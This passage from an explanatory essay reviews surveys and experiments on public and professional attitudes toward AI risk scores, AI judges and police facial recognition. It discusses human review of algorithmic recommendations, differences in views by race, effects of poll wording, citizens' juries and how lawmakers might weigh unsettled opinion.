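Most real tools advise a person, so a later study added that arrangement. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision was made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Adding the human reviewer eliminated the fairness gap, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but rated decisions made by a human and an AI together much like human decisions.

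This means a weak oversight rule could satisfy the public. Virginia requires only "the involvement of a human decision-maker". A judge who glances at each recommendation before signing it may look as fair as one who studies every file. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. Ben Green makes a similar criticism of oversight laws.

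The participants' ratings could still be reasonable. Someone who thinks only a fellow citizen should have power over a defendant may care that a person has the final say, however rarely that person uses it. But anyone who also cares about wrong decisions should care how closely that person reviews each case.

### Differences by race

In the same experiments, adding a human reviewer removed the whole fairness gap for White and conservative participants but only part of it for Black liberals. People who expect judges to treat them unfairly may be less reassured by the addition of one, although the experiments do not show that this is the reason.

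People's race could make them more or less favorable to judges' use of AI. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, a 2025 study of Black, Hispanic and White Americans, compares their views of judges who use AI and judges who rely on their own expertise. It notes that AI could reduce racial bias in judges' decisions or make it worse. As evidence that it could make bias worse, the study cites research in which language models showed hidden prejudice against speakers of African American English.

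Facial recognition divides people more clearly. In the Home Office survey, White respondents were more likely to support police use and Black respondents more likely to oppose it. Black respondents were also more likely to have heard a lot or a fair amount about it, so their opposition is unlikely to come from a lack of information. In an older Pew survey of Americans, Black respondents were far more likely than White ones to expect false arrests if police use became widespread, according to VentureBeat's *Some segments of the public support facial recognition use by police*.

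These worries have some basis. At a low cut-off, the British police's face search wrongly returned a candidate much more often for Black people than for white people. Many people in a national majority that favors the technology therefore face less of its risk.

### Police and lawyers

We might expect people who work in criminal justice to hold firmer views than the public. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments from late 2022. The 1,019 participants included police officers, lawyers and paralegals, but fewer than 30 judges.

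In the first experiment, they read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw advice, which they could use to revise their estimate. The researchers attributed the same advice to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the participant. They measured its influence as

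weight = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

A lawyer who first estimates 40%, receives advice of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Most participants (79%) gave the advice a weight below 0.5, which means they trusted themselves more than any adviser. But they gave the algorithm's advice about six percentage points more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12 points more than the survey's. In an earlier experiment with a national sample, the public also gave an algorithm six points more weight than a judge. Professionals and the public therefore seem to treat an algorithm's forecast similarly.

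In the second experiment, participants were asked whether they would approve a search of a suspect's home. The identification came from either an anonymous informant, an eyewitness or a facial recognition program, described as "75% (probable) sure". Support for the search was nearly identical with the eyewitness and the software, and about five percentage points higher than with the informant. Real facial recognition searches do not come with such a figure, and the chance that the identification is correct can be far lower when the picture is poor.

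In the third experiment, participants chose a prison sentence after an adviser recommended two years, well below the guideline range of 5 to 15 years. They stayed closer to the recommendation of a prosecutor or probation officer than to that of a judge or an algorithm. They may trust algorithms less to set punishments than to make forecasts. Leniency may also be more persuasive from a prosecutor, who would normally ask for a longer sentence.

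Participants' opinions of algorithms poorly predicted how they used the advice. One participant distrusted the algorithm, saying "I have no idea what it's calculating", but gave its advice more weight than average. Another said "Algorithms are good" but ignored the advice completely. Polling professionals only on whether they trust AI could therefore be very misleading about how they would use it.

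The survey ended less than three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed since. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a 2026 report in which every judge surveyed used generative AI and wanted to limit it to speeding up certain tasks. But the researchers chose early adopters, so the result is weak evidence about judges in general.

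### Signs that opinion is unsettled

If public opinion is undeveloped, many people are likely to say they are unsure, answer differently when a question's wording changes, or change their minds as they learn more.

Most of the public's uncertainty about AI in criminal justice is probably about AI in general. In the Pew Research Center poll, 17% were unsure about AI identifying suspects and 19% about it selecting jurors, but 14% were unsure about it forecasting the weather. Uncertainty about AI may also be growing. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who said they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them fell from 63% to 54%. The share who were unsure rose from 23% to 33%, while the share who said they would trust it stayed at 13%.

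Wording has a larger effect. Ipsos asked people whether police vans with live cameras on their local high street would make them feel safer, and 54% said yes. When the Home Office gave people a list of possible benefits of facial recognition, 23% selected feeling safer. The questions differ slightly, and people also find it easier to agree with a suggestion than to pick it from a list.

Headlines can make the same mixture of opinions look like support or fear. Face Int, a company that sells biometric security, published polling of 2,000 British adults in 2026. *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition* (Tarre, 2026) reported that 73% favored the use of facial recognition by police and security forces. GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*, which may cover the same poll, reported that 57% saw live facial recognition as a step towards a surveillance state. Many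 people presumably hold both views.

A change in someone's answer does not always mean that their opinion is weak. Accepting cameras at an airport but rejecting them in a residential street is coherent, because the places differ in danger and privacy. But many people who opposed live cameras outright had apparently not considered the most serious crimes before answering. In the Home Office survey, 8% said police should never use the cameras to find suspects. When the next question listed specific crimes, 54% of this group accepted them for murder, and only 30% still rejected them for every crime.

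Learning that police facial recognition exists does not seem to change many minds about it. In 2020, many members of British focus groups thought it was science fiction. A survey of 1,001 people in January 2026, published by the University of Reading, found more awareness, but support for using it in criminal investigations was about 90% in both years. Trust in the police to use it responsibly fell from 63% to about 55%.

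### Why people have not made up their minds

The simplest explanation is that few people know much about these tools. Only about 10% of people in the 2026 survey felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when facial recognition is used. Even among the legal professionals Kennedy and colleagues interviewed before their experiments, most did not realise that tools they often used were algorithms or AI.

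Direct experience is also rare, and defendants may not know that a face search led police to them. Among people in the Home Office survey who knew that police use facial recognition, only 11% had seen or heard of it in their own area.

Questions about "AI" also group very different technologies together. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten Americans think first of chatbots when they hear the term, and about one in ten think of robots and science fiction. Hardly anyone is likely to picture a bail score that adds up points for age and past convictions. A person's fear that ChatGPT will invent evidence doesn't show what they think of such a score.

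Some survey answers may reflect party politics. Gottfried and colleagues found that 74% of Democrats lacked confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up 20 points from 2024. Among Republicans, the share fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which is a more likely cause of these shifts than new thinking about AI.

The experiments have a different weakness. Participants read a few paragraphs about an invented stranger, and their answers affect no one. More than a fifth of the participants in Chen and colleagues' study could not correctly recall whether John Smith had had a hearing, which a real defendant would remember. Participants also joined through online panels, whose members may be more comfortable with computers than other people.

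Support for face searches barely changed as awareness grew, so low awareness probably explains less of the public's undeveloped views than one might expect. Vague poll questions are a larger problem for lawmakers. Some people may already have clear views on whether a face match justifies an arrest, but pollsters have asked only about facial recognition in general.

### What people conclude after hearing evidence

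Citizens' juries avoid some of these problems. Organisers choose a small group that resembles the population. Its members question experts and discuss what they hear, often for several days, before they vote or make recommendations.

In a study published in 2021, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran two five-day juries in Britain with 18 people each. The jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy in two medical cases, but valued explanations at least as much in one case on recruitment and one on criminal justice. The jurors, who had thought about the question for days, wanted different things from a machine depending on the decision, whereas the readers of the John Smith stories reacted similarly to a refund and a prison sentence.

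In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, brought together 50 people to consider facial recognition and similar technologies. They called for stronger laws, an independent body to oversee the technology, and minimum standards for its use. These proposals are more specific than the support most polls measure, and many people who have not taken part in such discussions agree with part of them. Liberty's *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* (2026) reports a poll that the civil liberties group commissioned, in which more than four in ten people said police should use facial recognition only once laws regulate it.

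Many people may assume that such laws already exist. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, based on a survey of over 2,000 adults in June 2025, reports that many people don't know how little regulation there is. Someone who supports police use because they assume strict laws govern it might answer differently after learning otherwise.

A jury's conclusions also depend on the evidence its organisers choose. The University of Reading survey team emphasises that the leading algorithms now have false positive rates below 0.5% for non-white faces. The National Physical Laboratory found a rate of 5.5% for Black people when it tested the British police's system at a low cut-off. Both figures can be correct because they concern different systems and cut-offs, but if a jury heard only one of them, its verdict might depend on which one it heard.

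### Where majorities are firm

The public does have stable opinions on some questions. Support for police face searches has stayed high for years and across different pollsters. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, notes that independent surveys found results similar to the Home Office's. But people don't support everything police might do with AI. In an Ipsos survey, 46% thought the service would get worse if chatbots handled non-urgent enquiries to police.

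People are also fairly consistent about fully automated courts. *Algorithms in the court*, a study of how people see automation in judging, describes mixed results on whether people generally find algorithms less fair, but finds that people tend to trust human judges more. In the Pew poll, nine times as many Americans wanted AI to have no role in selecting jurors as wanted it to have a big role.

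Public opinion is therefore clearest at the two extremes. Most people accept software that helps police find a suspect, and most prefer not to let a machine judge a case alone. Much less is known about their views on the arrangements in between, where most real tools operate. None of these polls includes results on whether people would let a judge override a risk score, whether they would allow overrides only in favour of release, or what they think police should have to check before arresting someone based on a face match.

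### How much weight unsettled opinion should carry

The public has the best claim to be heard on questions of value. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, lowering the cut-off caused four needless detentions for every rearrest it avoided. No expert can calculate whether that is worth it, but a pollster could ask citizens about that exact trade-off. Their answers would be much more useful than their general feelings about AI.

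A majority's opinion should count for little on questions of fact. If most people believe a score is accurate but a test shows that it isn't, the court should follow the test. The same applies if people distrust a score that works well, although the court would then have to explain the evidence.

Public confidence still has practical value. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people who think a court treated them fairly are more likely to accept its decision. But their later finding about cursory review shows that a court could win that confidence with little effort. A court that wanted only to appear fair could have a judge sign every recommendation, so approval ratings are poor evidence that oversight works.

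There are also limits to what a majority can decide. The rule against arrest without probable cause protects a suspect even if 90% of the public supports face searches, and it matters most to people in a position the majority does not expect to be in. When a tool's errors fall mainly on one group, lawmakers have good reason to give that group's objections more weight than its share of the population would suggest.

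Existing practice also harms people, so public indecision is not a reason to keep it. Judges in Utah required cash bail more often when they had no risk score, and nobody had asked voters to approve that practice either. Where opinion is unsettled, lawmakers could prefer choices that are easy to reverse. For example, they could authorise a tool for three years, ask a citizens' jury where to set the cut-off, and require a new vote once the results are public. Green's proposal for public review before adoption would give citizens a say earlier, but they would have to judge the tool before seeing how it worked in their own courts.
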